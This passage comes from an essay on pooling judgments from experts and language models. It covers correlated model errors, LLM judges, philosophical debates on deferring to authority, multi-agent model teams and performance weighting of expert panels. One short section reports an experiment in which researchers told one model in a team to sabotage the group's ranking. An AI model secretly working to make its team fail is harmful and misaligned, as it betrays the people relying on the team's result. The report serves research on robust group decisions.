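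Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though, because the effective number was only 2.67 on the 179 items for which at least 80% of the people agreed. People did better on the same material, with ten human answers worth between four and six independent ones.

### Which models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a public ranking with four-option questions, pairs among 71 models did so 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On a larger ranking with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

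When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, by about two points on Helm and seven on the larger ranking. Models built on the same architecture agreed about eight points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to the Helm data that predicts 60% agreement on joint mistakes for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. A panel of the best available models will therefore tend to include ones that make the same mistakes.

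Shared mistakes can distort rankings when one model grades the others. If a candidate gives the same wrong answer that the judge would give, the judge marks it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is different.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't by itself measure shared error. But if the models all underrated an applicant for the same reason, no firm would have interviewed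 that person.

### An exam on Colombian law

More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and three others also beat the vote.

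At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen independent agents guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7%. The figure therefore does not support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" the answer. They also conclude that no method of combining the models can recover it without known answers, but this does not follow because they tried only majority voting.

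They also report that the models cluster by ability rather than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they measured agreement on all answers, including right ones, and two models that are right 90.5% and 86.9% of the time must agree on at least 77% of questions. Kim and colleagues' figures are better evidence that strong models make the same mistakes, because they count only cases where both models are wrong.

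Faulty questions can create shared mistakes too. All 15 models got the same five questions wrong. One of these referred to a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and one was about a point that legal scholars dispute. If the answer key is wrong or arbitrary, good agents will all "fail" in the same way. As models improve, such questions cause a larger share of their remaining mistakes, which might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared error.

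### Whether a follower's opinion counts

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the opinion of someone who believes a claim because another person told them. In Goldman's extreme case, a guru's followers would believe anything he said, so their agreement adds no weight to his opinion. Some philosophers have generalised this into a rule that only independent opinions count in a disagreement.

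Jennifer Lackey rejected that rule in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). Most people who rely on an expert have reasons to think the expert reliable, would notice some kinds of mistake, and take responsibility for what they believe. Their agreement has passed a check, so it should count for something. Lackey thinks that someone who would accept anything the expert said isn't a peer.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a follower adds. What matters is whether she is more likely to accept the expert's answer if it is right than if it is wrong. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, and a colleague who reads his reasoning accepts 95% of his right answers and 60% of his wrong ones. When she accepts, the odds that he is right go from 9 to 1 to

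9 × 0.95 / 0.60 = 14.25 to 1,

or from 90% to 93%. An independent expert of the same quality would have raised them to 81 to 1, or 99%. The colleague's endorsement is worth about as much as the vote of an independent adviser who is right 61% of the time. A follower who accepts everything multiplies the odds by one.

So Lackey is right that dependent opinions can add evidence, but they may add only a little. If all the followers make the same check, such as comparing the answer with the same textbook, they will all accept it or all reject it, so having more followers doesn't add more evidence.

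Zach Barnett proposed another test in 2019, under which two people's shared opinion is worth no more than one person's if one could have predicted with certainty that they would agree. This seems correct, but when agreement is less than certain, predictability is a poor guide by itself, because two excellent independent experts also agree most of the time. The colleague above accepts the expert's answer 91.5% of the time, and two independent experts who are each right 97% of the time would agree even more often. One also has to know how likely the agreement would have been if the expert were wrong.

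Followers also choose whom to follow, and a careful choice is evidence that the expert is reliable in general. That evidence belongs in the estimate of his accuracy. Someone who has already raised that estimate because sensible people trust him shouldn't also count those people as votes on each question.

### Beliefs that people bring to a field

A field can reach a consensus without its members copying each other if people who already believe its theories are more likely to join. Suppose 10% of students believe a theory, and believers are 20 times as likely as the others to specialise in it. Then 69% of new specialists believe it before they begin their studies. An outsider who polls them learns who enters the field but little about whether the theory is true. The outsider would learn more by asking how many have changed their minds since they joined, and in which direction.

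Members of a group with unusual opinions may know better than outsiders how the group came to hold them. Suppose a growers' association believes that a new fungus is spreading, while most people give this a 20% chance. Ordinary growers may have become alarmed after a survey that had an 80% chance of causing alarm if the fungus was spreading and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Or the association may have attracted people who were already alarmed and would have said the same whether or not the fungus was spreading.

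| What someone knows | Chance that the fungus is spreading |
|---|---|
| The alarm came from the survey | 67% |
| Either explanation, equally likely | 29% |
| The members were alarmed from the start | 20% |

A member who knows that the survey caused the alarm can reasonably be much more confident than an outsider who doesn't know what caused it, without claiming that her friends are cleverer than other people. By the same reasoning, a member who knows that everyone was already alarmed before joining should defer to the association less than an outsider would.

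The argument has two weaknesses. First, if outsiders have read the survey and still aren't worried, their doubt is evidence too, and members can't dismiss it as uninformed. Second, people are poor judges of where their own group's beliefs came from. Almost every group thinks it reached its views by looking at the evidence, so a member who concludes that nearly all her group's unusual views are justified should doubt her account of how the group formed them.

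### Tracing sources

The most direct way to reduce shared errors or allow for them is to ask agents what their answers are based on. Suppose the odds of frost start at 1 to 1. A grower's two advisers have both read a public forecast that triples the odds, and each has also taken a separate measurement that triples them again. Both therefore say 9 to 1, or 90%. Multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1, but this counts the public forecast twice. The grower should divide by three, which gives 27 to 1, or 96%. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies this kind of problem, in which experts' opinions depend on each other because the experts share information.

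To make the correction, she needs to know what the shared evidence was and how strong it was. People often forget where they learned something, and developers seldom publish all the text a model was trained on. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

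### Answers before discussion

Agents who answer before they hear from each other can't copy each other's answers, which is why waiting helped the scientists in Huang's simulation. But answering separately doesn't remove mistakes that agents learned from a common source. Kohli's judges never saw each other's verdicts, yet nine of them provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

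Discussion can also correct mistakes. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of five copies of a model revise their answers to school arithmetic problems after reading each other's, accuracy rose from 34% to 62%. The gain was almost the same with one other copy as with 29. Much of it probably came from a second chance to think, because the models had to give their first answers before explaining them. An assessor can record everyone's separate answer first and then allow discussion. The separate answers show how much support there was, and agreement reached in discussion shouldn't count as several more votes.

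### Choosing agents for different errors

Someone who can choose the agents should look for ones that make different mistakes as well as few of them. According to Broomell and Budescu, Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation in a group can be worth more than adding a better expert who doesn't. Say the grower's adviser typically misses the night's low temperature by 1 °C. If she adds an equally good adviser whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with his, the average of their forecasts typically misses by 0.95 °C. If she instead adds a worse one, who typically misses by 1.5 °C but errs independently, the average misses by 0.90 °C. But if the independent adviser typically missed by 2 °C, an equal average would miss by 1.1 °C, and she would do better with her first adviser alone.

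Turkmen and colleagues tested this on language models that judged whether given answers to medical exam questions were right. Their method adds models one at a time, each time choosing the one that supplies the most new information about the right answer. The five models it chose had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. A rule that penalised similarity did worse, at about 17.3%, because it brought in models that were right only about two thirds of the time.

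The gain is small. In one run, the best single model had an error rate of 16.9%. Combining the five most accurate models didn't improve on that, and choosing the models carefully improved on it only slightly. The method also used more than 6,000 questions with known answers to learn which models complement each other, and the grower won't have that many for her advisers.

Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, suggests training experts so that their opinions are relatively independent. This is easier with programs than with people, since a developer can give two programs different data. Fortuna and Bertalanič instead mixed existing models. On Fermi problems, a team of five different small models beat each of its members, but on questions with a single right answer, their mixed teams did no better than the strongest member.

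### Discounting duplicates

If the grower has to work with the advisers she has, she can reduce the weight of those who err together. Exact copies should share a single vote. This also removes the incentive to create copies, which matters when anyone can run the same program under ten names. For partial copies, a rough rule is to divide each log-odds weight in a group of *m* similar agents by the same quantity that appears in the effective number,

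1 + (m − 1)r.

With three advisers who are right 70% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, the divisor is 1.8. This lowers their combined weight from 2.54 to 1.41, below the expert's 2.20. When all three disagree with her, the expert therefore has a 69% chance of being right. The exact figure for the newspaper example was 72%.

*r* is hard to estimate. With 40 nights of known answers, the standard error of the correlation between two advisers' errors is about 0.16. The grower's choice between the expert and the three others changed at a correlation of 0.05, and she would need about 3,100 nights to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. With nine agents there are 36 correlations to estimate, which is probably why Kohli's correlation-based weights helped on one test and hurt on another. A single average correlation for the whole group is much easier to estimate,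 and in Kohli's data it stabilized after about 200 items. The grower can learn more by asking the three advisers where they get their forecasts.

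## Following an expert outright or combining the expert's view with others

Suppose the grower has found an adviser who is clearly better than she is at forecasting frost. One evening he predicts frost, but she has looked at the sky and doubts it. She could replace her opinion with his, or treat his forecast as strong evidence and weigh it against what she has seen.

### Replacing one's own reasons

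Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that the grower should adopt his opinion. Under her "preemption thesis", someone who recognises an authority on a question should believe what the authority believes, and the authority's belief should replace all her own reasons on that question. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Her example is a driver at a red light, who may be in a hurry and may worry about a fine. If the driver accepts the law's authority, she stops because the law requires it, without weighing her other reasons.

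The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz imagines someone who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does. This person makes up his own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. He is wrong only as often as the authority when he ends up agreeing with it, but more often when he still disagrees. Raz concludes that the person can match the authority's record only by following it every time.

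When the grower was right 80% of the time and her adviser 90%, they disagreed on 260 nights in a thousand. If she followed her own view on a random half of those nights and his on the rest, she would be right on 850 of the thousand nights, compared with 900 if she always followed him.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats guess which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of their guesses, so they are right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

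Supporters of preemption also warn against counting evidence twice. If the adviser has already allowed for the clear sky, the grower shouldn't raise his probability of frost because she can see that the sky is clear. Statisticians would say that his forecast "screens off" the sky, meaning that once she knows the forecast, she learns nothing more about the chance of frost from the sky. But she would lose information if she ignored evidence that he hasn't used. The man in Elga's example has such evidence, because he secretly seeded the clouds.

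### Lackey's objections

Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption, the view that an authority's judgment should replace a person's other evidence instead of being weighed against it. She does so partly because of how it handles outrageous advice. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski argues that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because he is surer that the dose is wrong than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey asks how the advice could seem outrageous to a patient who has set aside everything else he knows about pills. He has to compare the advice with his other evidence, which preemption rules out.

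Some people also never lose faith in a bad authority. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that she will do better by believing what her group's leaders teach, because the group shaped the beliefs she uses to make that judgment. Lackey objects that, on Zagzebski's account, the beliefs she takes from those leaders would be rational.

Preemption also helps little when two authorities contradict each other, since it doesn't let the listener weigh one's testimony against the other's. A supporter could reply that the listener should first decide which authority is better and then follow only that one, as under a rule of precedence, but she would still have to weigh the two authorities against each other at that earlier stage.

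Lackey also worries that a listener who stops trusting an authority after relying on it for years may have very little to go on. While she relied on it, she had no reason to gather evidence or listen to opposing views.

She has three replies to the argument from track records. First, the argument's supporters can't recommend always following an authority while making an exception for outrageous advice. Second, even if it were best to always follow the authority, a listener could do so without setting her own reasons aside, by giving the authority's opinion enough weight to outweigh them every time. Third, some policies do better than always following the authority, such as following it except when one knows that it is wrong.

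Whether such a policy helps the grower depends on how well she recognises the exceptions. Suppose that on 50 of the 260 nights when they disagree, she feels certain that the adviser is wrong, and she overrules him only then. If she is right on 40 of the 50, she will be right on 930 nights in a thousand instead of 900. If she is right on only 15, she will be right on 880. On a yes-or-no question, overruling him helps only if she is right more than half the time she does it. Feeling certain is a poor guide by itself, so she needs a record of how often she was right when she felt that way.

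### The expert as adviser

Lackey proposes that people should always treat an expert's testimony as evidence to weigh with everything else they know, as juries do when each side in a trial calls its own expert. On this model, a good expert also explains her reasons and answers questions. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who correctly tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but knows this only because a reliable colleague told her the diagnosis, without the test results or the reasoning. Matilda couldn't answer the patient's questions about the diagnosis, which Lackey thinks an expert should be able to do. Under the authority model, "because I'm an authority" would be a sufficient answer.

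John Hardwig argues that laypeople often have to rely on experts blindly. A juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue has no evidence to weigh against a forensic scientist's testimony. Lackey replies that the juror may have plenty of evidence that the scientist is reliable. The juror can give the scientist's testimony so much weight that he is almost certain to believe it, which may look like blind faith but isn't.

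Her claim that the adviser model makes experts easier to identify is less convincing. She points out that even someone who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can tell which explains things more clearly or listens better. That may be enough for a family who want a hospital ethicist to help them think through a decision. But the grower wants to know whether there will be frost, and the expert who listens better may forecast it less accurately.

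Other philosophers take positions in between. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that authorities give preemptive reasons but rejects Zagzebski's attempt to justify them by analogy with political authority. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower thesis that lets a person disagree with an authority in limited cases. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that people should not always add an authority's reasons to their own, nor always replace their own with them.

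### Reflection and Total Trust

When experts give probabilities, following them outright means copying those probabilities. Elga used this condition to define an expert, and philosophers call it Reflection. If it has to hold for every claim, it fails for experts who are unsure that they are the expert. Suppose I want to defer to the best-informed forecaster in the county, whoever that is, and a forecaster named Carol is only 70% sure that she is the best informed. If I assume that she is, I have to be 100% sure of it, but copying her probabilities would make me only 70% sure.

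One repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinion Carol would have if she learned that she was the best informed. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that this is too lenient. A person can satisfy New Reflection while knowing that the expert gives the truth a probability of only 20%, because the principle concerns what the expert would think after learning something more.

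They suggest instead that you defer to an expert if you would rather let her make any decision for you, using her probabilities and your goals, than make it yourself with your present opinions. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

If you learn that the expert expects at least 10 mm of rain, you should expect at least 10 mm too, though your figure needn't match hers. Likewise, if you learn that she expects at most 10 mm, you should expect at most 10 mm.

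Dorst and colleagues also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure. They count a measure as reasonable if it rewards people for giving their real estimates. The Brier score is one such measure, but expecting the expert to do better on that score alone isn't enough for Total Trust.

If Total Trust covers every subject and the expert is certain that she is the expert, it requires you to copy her probabilities, as Reflection does. But most trust is local, and you can totally trust such an expert on a single subject without copying her probabilities.

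### Alice's forecasts

*Local Trust*, a post based on the paper by Dorst and colleagues, illustrates this with a forecaster called Alice, whose probability for rain is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Over 300 days, her record would look like this:

| Alice's probability of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 75% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 25% |
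| 0% | 60 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 120 of the 300 days, so before hearing from Alice you should think rain is 40% likely. When she says 75%, you should think it is 70% likely, so you don't reflect her. But you do totally trust her about rain. On the 120 days when she says at least 75%, it rains 90 times, or exactly 75%. On the 180 days when she says at most 25%, it rains 30 times, or 17%. The condition for total trust also holds at the remaining thresholds.

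Now suppose someone offers you a bet on rain each day. You can decide whether to take it using only your 40%, let Alice decide using her own probability, or hear her forecast and decide using the share in the last column. The table shows your total winnings over 300 days for three different bets.

| The bet each day | You decide from 40% | Alice decides | You decide after hearing Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
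| Win $10 if it rains, lose $10 if not | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Win $28 if it rains, lose $72 if not | $0 | $360 | $560 |
| Win $80 if it rains, lose $20 if not | $6,000 | $7,200 | $7,200 |

The second bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Alice takes it whenever she says 75%, and loses you $200 in total on those days. But she also takes it on the 20 days when she is certain, and wins you $560. You would do better still if you heard her forecast and bet only on those 20 days. Whatever the stakes, you never do worse on average by letting her decide than by relying on your own forecast of 40%.

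Alice is as overconfident as Total Trust allows. If it rained on only 65 of the 100 days when she said 75%, letting her decide on the second bet would lose you $140 overall, and you would do better to refuse it every day.

A reader commented under the post that the listener seems to know more about Alice's calibration than Alice does. The reply was that Alice is an expert on rain and needn't be an expert on her own judgement. Suppose you start with a 50% chance of rain, and Alice always says 60% or 40%. If it always rains after she says 60% and never after she says 40%, she is far too cautious, but you should still prefer her probabilities to your own 50%.

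### What this settles about preemption

Raz is right that always following a better judge can beat relying on one's own opinion. But he compares this with a poor way of combining the two opinions, in which the person adds a fixed weight to the authority's side. Someone who works out what the authority's answer implies can do better than either, as in the second bet.

The example counts against copying Alice's number, but it doesn't show that the listener should also use her own evidence about the weather. The listener's advantage comes from knowing that Alice's 75% should be read as 70%, which is knowledge about Alice, not the weather. Someone who accepted preemption could set aside all her own reasons about the weather and still make this correction. Showing that the listener's own evidence is worth using requires a case like another example in *Local Trust*, where a doctor says a treatment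 has a 70% chance of working and the patient knows something relevant about her own medical history.

You would also need a long record to make the correction. If it rains after only 70% of Alice's 75% forecasts, you would need about 600 of those forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At her rate, that would take 1,800 days. With a shorter record, it may be better to accept her 75% than to adjust it by guesswork.

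Total Trust also doesn't determine what to do when two experts disagree. You could totally trust both Alice and a second forecaster, compared with your own opinion, and hear 75% from one and 25% from the other. You would then need a pooling formula or a ranking of the two, and have to know how much of their evidence they share.

Dorst and colleagues conjectured that totally trusting an expert on a subject is always enough to make you prefer her decisions on that subject, but they proved only the converse. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain, total trust is enough, because every decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below certain thresholds.

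### Teams of language models with one expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group of language models would defer to a member who knew more. Four models first answered separately, then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

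In the NASA Moon Survival exercise, the team imagines that it has crash-landed on the moon and ranks 15 items by usefulness. The researchers made one member the expert by giving it NASA's reasoning about every item. In some runs, they also told the team who the expert was. They measured a ranking's error by adding up how many places each item was from its position in NASA's ranking.

The expert alone had an average error of about 15, and the team's error was about 25 whether or not it knew who the expert was. Lost at Sea is a similar exercise about a yacht fire. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates and can find the best one only by using information that some members don't have. The researchers also ran versions with the expert information divided among the members, and in some runs they told the team who knew what. The table shows how much larger the team's error was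 than that of a single model with all the information.

| | One expert, not named | One expert, named | Several experts, not named | Several experts, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 78.7% | 81.8% | 113.4% | 110.1% |
| Lost at Sea | 55.6% | 58.6% | 50.1% | 42.1% |
| Student Body President | 98.7% | 73.5% | 66.0% | 17.3% |

Naming the expert made no clear difference on the two survival tasks, where standard errors were about 7 to 19 percentage points. It helped more on the Student Body President task, especially when each member knew about a different candidate.

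When all four members had the full NASA information, the team's error was 16, close to a single expert's, so discussion alone didn't cause the errors. They arose when three members lacked the information and had to decide what to do with the expert's answer. Their instructions were to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason and avoid compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and their suits controlled temperature. Another member acknowledged the point, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

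Pappu and colleagues had another model label moves such as compromising and deferring in 30 discussions per task. On the NASA task, teams whose members proposed more compromises did worse relative to their expert (correlation of 0.55 with the performance gap), and teams that deferred more did better (−0.44). The pattern was similar for Student Body President but not statistically significant for Lost at Sea. These correlations don't establish cause, since members may compromise more when a discussion is already going badly. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert.

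Pappu and colleagues use the preemption thesis to interpret the results, and blame the models for treating the expert's view as evidence to combine with their own. But the results don't count against Lackey's model, because the expert had the reasoning behind the official answer and the others didn't. A team that weighed the evidence properly would have given the expert nearly all the weight. Moving an item partway toward each member's preference is closer to equal weighting.

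The survival and election tasks used only GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Telling the team that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly, in a prompt found by automated search, reduced the error on the NASA task from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone had an error of 13.6. A team instructed to copy the expert has little reason to hold a discussion, since a rule that the expert decides would give the expert's answer.

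### When the expert changes with each question

The researchers also gave teams of generally stronger models 100 questions from each of five standard tests, including GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Here the "expert" on each question was whichever model had answered it correctly. If several had, the researchers picked one at random, and if none had, they used the model with the best overall score.

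| Share right | MMLU Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without discussion | 83% | 73% | 44% | 14% | 61% |
| Team, expert not named | 86% | 76% | 51% | 28% | 63% |
| Team, expert named | 86% | 83% | 60% | 36% | 75% |
| Best individual model | 86.5% | 78% | 52% | 29% | 73.5% |
| At least one member right | 91.8% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 47.5% | 79% |

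Pappu and colleagues judge the teams against the last row, which is a high standard. Reaching it would require picking out the right answer every time any member gave it, even if that member had guessed. If four models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 68% of the time.

The teams look much better when measured against the best individual model. When they didn't know who the expert was, they came within two points of that model on four of the five tests. They were more than ten points behind on MATH-500, but two of the four members solved fewer than 40% of those problems. When told who the expert was, the teams beat the best individual model on four tests, including GPQA Diamond by 83% to 78%. Each of those two percentages is based on only 100 questions, so each has a standard error of about four points.

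For the teams with a named expert, the researchers also used the answer key to choose the expert, which no real team could do. On SimpleQA, the prompt even described the expert's first answer as "known to be correct". The gains show that models can use such a hint, but a team that had to find its own expert couldn't expect those gains.

Teams that knew who the expert was had losses of 24% on Humanity's Last Exam and 6.5% on GPQA Diamond. The paper's conclusion gives losses of 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is", but the 41.1% comes from teams that didn't know. Those teams scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, against a reference score of 47.5%.

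### Human teams and saboteurs

Pappu and colleagues contrast their results with research on human teams. They cite Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002) and two early-1980s studies by Yetton and Bottger as evidence that human teams reliably match their best member once they know who it is. When a team doesn't know who its best member is, it usually beats only its average member. The language model teams also beat their average member.

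The contrast is suggestive, but Pappu and colleagues didn't run human teams under the same conditions. Their expert models had also received the information just before the task, whereas a human expert may have years of experience to draw on when defending an answer. The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to be too agreeable, but they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked such training.

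Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. In another experiment, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly. None of the others had expert information. The team's results were only slightly worse, perhaps because the others diluted the saboteur's influence as they had diluted the expert's. This is weak evidence, since there were only three runs per condition.

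A team that always follows its named expert has no protection if the wrong person is named. On the NASA task, the worst possible ranking has an error of 112. Suppose that following a real expert gives an error of 15, and that discussion gives an error of about 25 whether the named member is an expert or a saboteur who offers the worst ranking. Following the named member outright then gives a lower error on average only if the chance that this member is a saboteur is below about 10%.

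## Testing whether weighting beats equal votes, and keeping the weights current

The grower has spent several seasons scoring her advisers and working out how much weight to give each. A plain average of their forecasts would have required none of that work, and it can be more accurate than a weighted one.

### How estimated weights can do harm

Suppose two advisers forecast each night's lowest temperature. Their errors are independent and average out to zero, but one typically misses by 1 °C and the other by 1.2 °C. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so the better adviser should get

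w* = 1.2² / (1² + 1.2²) = 0.59.

The grower doesn't know these error sizes and has to estimate them. If she gives the better adviser a weight of *w* instead of w*, the expected squared error of her average rises by

(1² + 1.2²) × (w − w*)².

With equal weights, *w* is 0.5, which is off by 0.09. If she estimates the weights from ten nights, *w* is typically off by 0.15, so the equal average does better. The result changes if the weaker adviser typically misses by 2 °C.

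| Typical error of the average | Weaker adviser misses by 1.2 °C | Weaker adviser misses by 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.78 °C | 1.12 °C |
| Weights estimated from ten nights | 0.80 °C | 0.93 °C |
| Best possible weights | 0.77 °C | 0.89 °C |

When the advisers are nearly equal, even perfect weights gain only about 0.01 °C, and she needs about 30 nights of records before estimated weights beat equal ones. When the advisers differ a lot, ten nights are plenty.

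Economists had long noticed that simple averages of forecasts often beat averages with carefully fitted weights, a pattern they called the forecast combination puzzle. In 2009 Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis attributed it to error in estimating the weights. They also supported the common advice to ignore correlations between forecasters' errors when fitting weights. These correlations affect the ideal weights, but each one is another quantity to estimate from the same short record.

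Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, point out two drawbacks of equal weighting. A diverse group's pooled range can be too wide to be useful, and analysts still have to choose between a mean, a median and other averages. Hemming and colleagues tried performance weighting on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and found that it can improve on equal weights, but that this can't be guaranteed in advance.

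### Performance weighting in real studies

Most of the evidence on expert panels concerns the Classical Model. Cooke, who developed it, also co-wrote two of its largest tests, so the critics' results matter too.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 professional studies. They first tested the weights in-sample, on the same questions that produced them. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study, and its combined score was typically 3.4 times as high. That lead is partly due to the cutoff, which the analyst chose using those same questions. Without a cutoff, performance weighting scored lower than equal weighting in six studies.

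An out-of-sample test uses questions that had no part in setting the weights. The answers to the questions of interest seldom arrive in time, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions. Robert Clemen, who first questioned the model's out-of-sample performance in 2008, held back one seed at a time. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every split in 2014. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seeds and tested them on the remaining 20%, averaging over all such splits. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi repeated that test on a larger collection.

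| Test | Seeds used for testing | Studies in which performance weighting did better |
|---|---|---|
| Colson and Cooke, in-sample | The ones that set the weights | 32 of 33 |
| Clemen | One held back at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke, out-of-sample | 20% held back | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues, out-of-sample | 20% held back | 42 of 49 |

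If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins out of 33 would happen about 0.1% of the time, and nine or more out of 14 would happen 21% of the time. The 49 studies include the earlier 33, so the last two rows aren't independent evidence. If none of the earlier results changed, performance weighting won in all 16 added studies.

Performance weighting's advantage over equal weighting is much smaller out of sample. In the 33 studies, the typical score ratio fell from 3.4 in sample to 1.4 out of sample. Individual studies ranged from 7.5 to 0.44, and at 0.44 performance weighting scored less than half as well as equal weighting.

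Performance weighting also won because its narrower ranges made it more informative, even though it was less well calibrated. In the 49 studies, its out-of-sample calibration score averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss modest, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. But a test on two or three questions can hardly detect poor calibration. If one of two true values falls outside the forecast's 90% range, the score is still about 0.19, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Someone who mainly fears that an extreme value will fall outside the range may therefore prefer equal weights.

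### The dispute over leaving one question out

Lin and Cheng (2009) also held back one question at a time in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. Performance weighting's score dropped considerably, and the method no longer clearly beat equal weighting. Both methods beat the best single expert. They concluded that seed questions might still help to find good experts, but doubted whether the questions were worth the extra effort.

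Cooke objects that this kind of test is biased against performance weighting. He imagines two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, so the combined forecast is a 50% chance of heads. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. The analyst then tests this forecast on the tail she removed. Over ten tosses, this makes the observed results look about 100 times less likely under the combined forecast than they were.

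The example is correct for a perfectly balanced record. But the bias disappears when averaged over all the records the coin could produce, if the score is a sum of the scores on each question. The Classical Model's score is not such a sum, so Lin and Cheng's test may have understated its performance, though the example doesn't show by how much. Colson and Cooke also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the model's standard software.

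### Real differences between experts

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts' scores are due to luck. They shuffled each panel's answers among its experts, so that a "scrambled expert" might have one real expert's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If the differences were due to luck, the real panels would look like the scrambled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in at least 95% of its scrambled versions. Luck alone would be expected to produce this result in only two or three studies.

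This result doesn't support their conclusion that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights. The two temperature advisers differ in skill, since one misses by 1 °C and the other by 1.2 °C, but weights estimated from ten nights still do worse than equal ones. The shuffling test shows that experts differ in skill, but only the out-of-sample tests show whether a dozen seed questions are enough to measure those differences usefully.

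The weights can also be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, the researchers calculated the weights from every possible group of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can support the method without supporting any particular set of weights.

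How the analyst combines the forecasts can matter more than the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, while the correct number was 200. The median of their pooled probability distributions was close to 200, even with equal weights.

Across 570 such questions, pooling whole distributions with equal weights cut the typical error by 32% compared with averaging the middle estimates. Performance weights brought the total reduction to 39%. The paper calls this a 65% reduction, but 65% is how much larger the old error was than the new one. The additional gain from weighting is also in-sample.

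### Two experiments with language models

Results with language models show a similar contrast. Weighting gained 5.5 points when Rozza and colleagues combined nine small models, but between 0 and 0.2 points when Kohli weighted nine judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers. Rozza and colleagues used eight answers per model and Kohli used one per judge, but the contrast is even larger with one answer each.

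| Share right, one answer per model | Rozza and colleagues | Kohli, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 75.0% | 71.8% |
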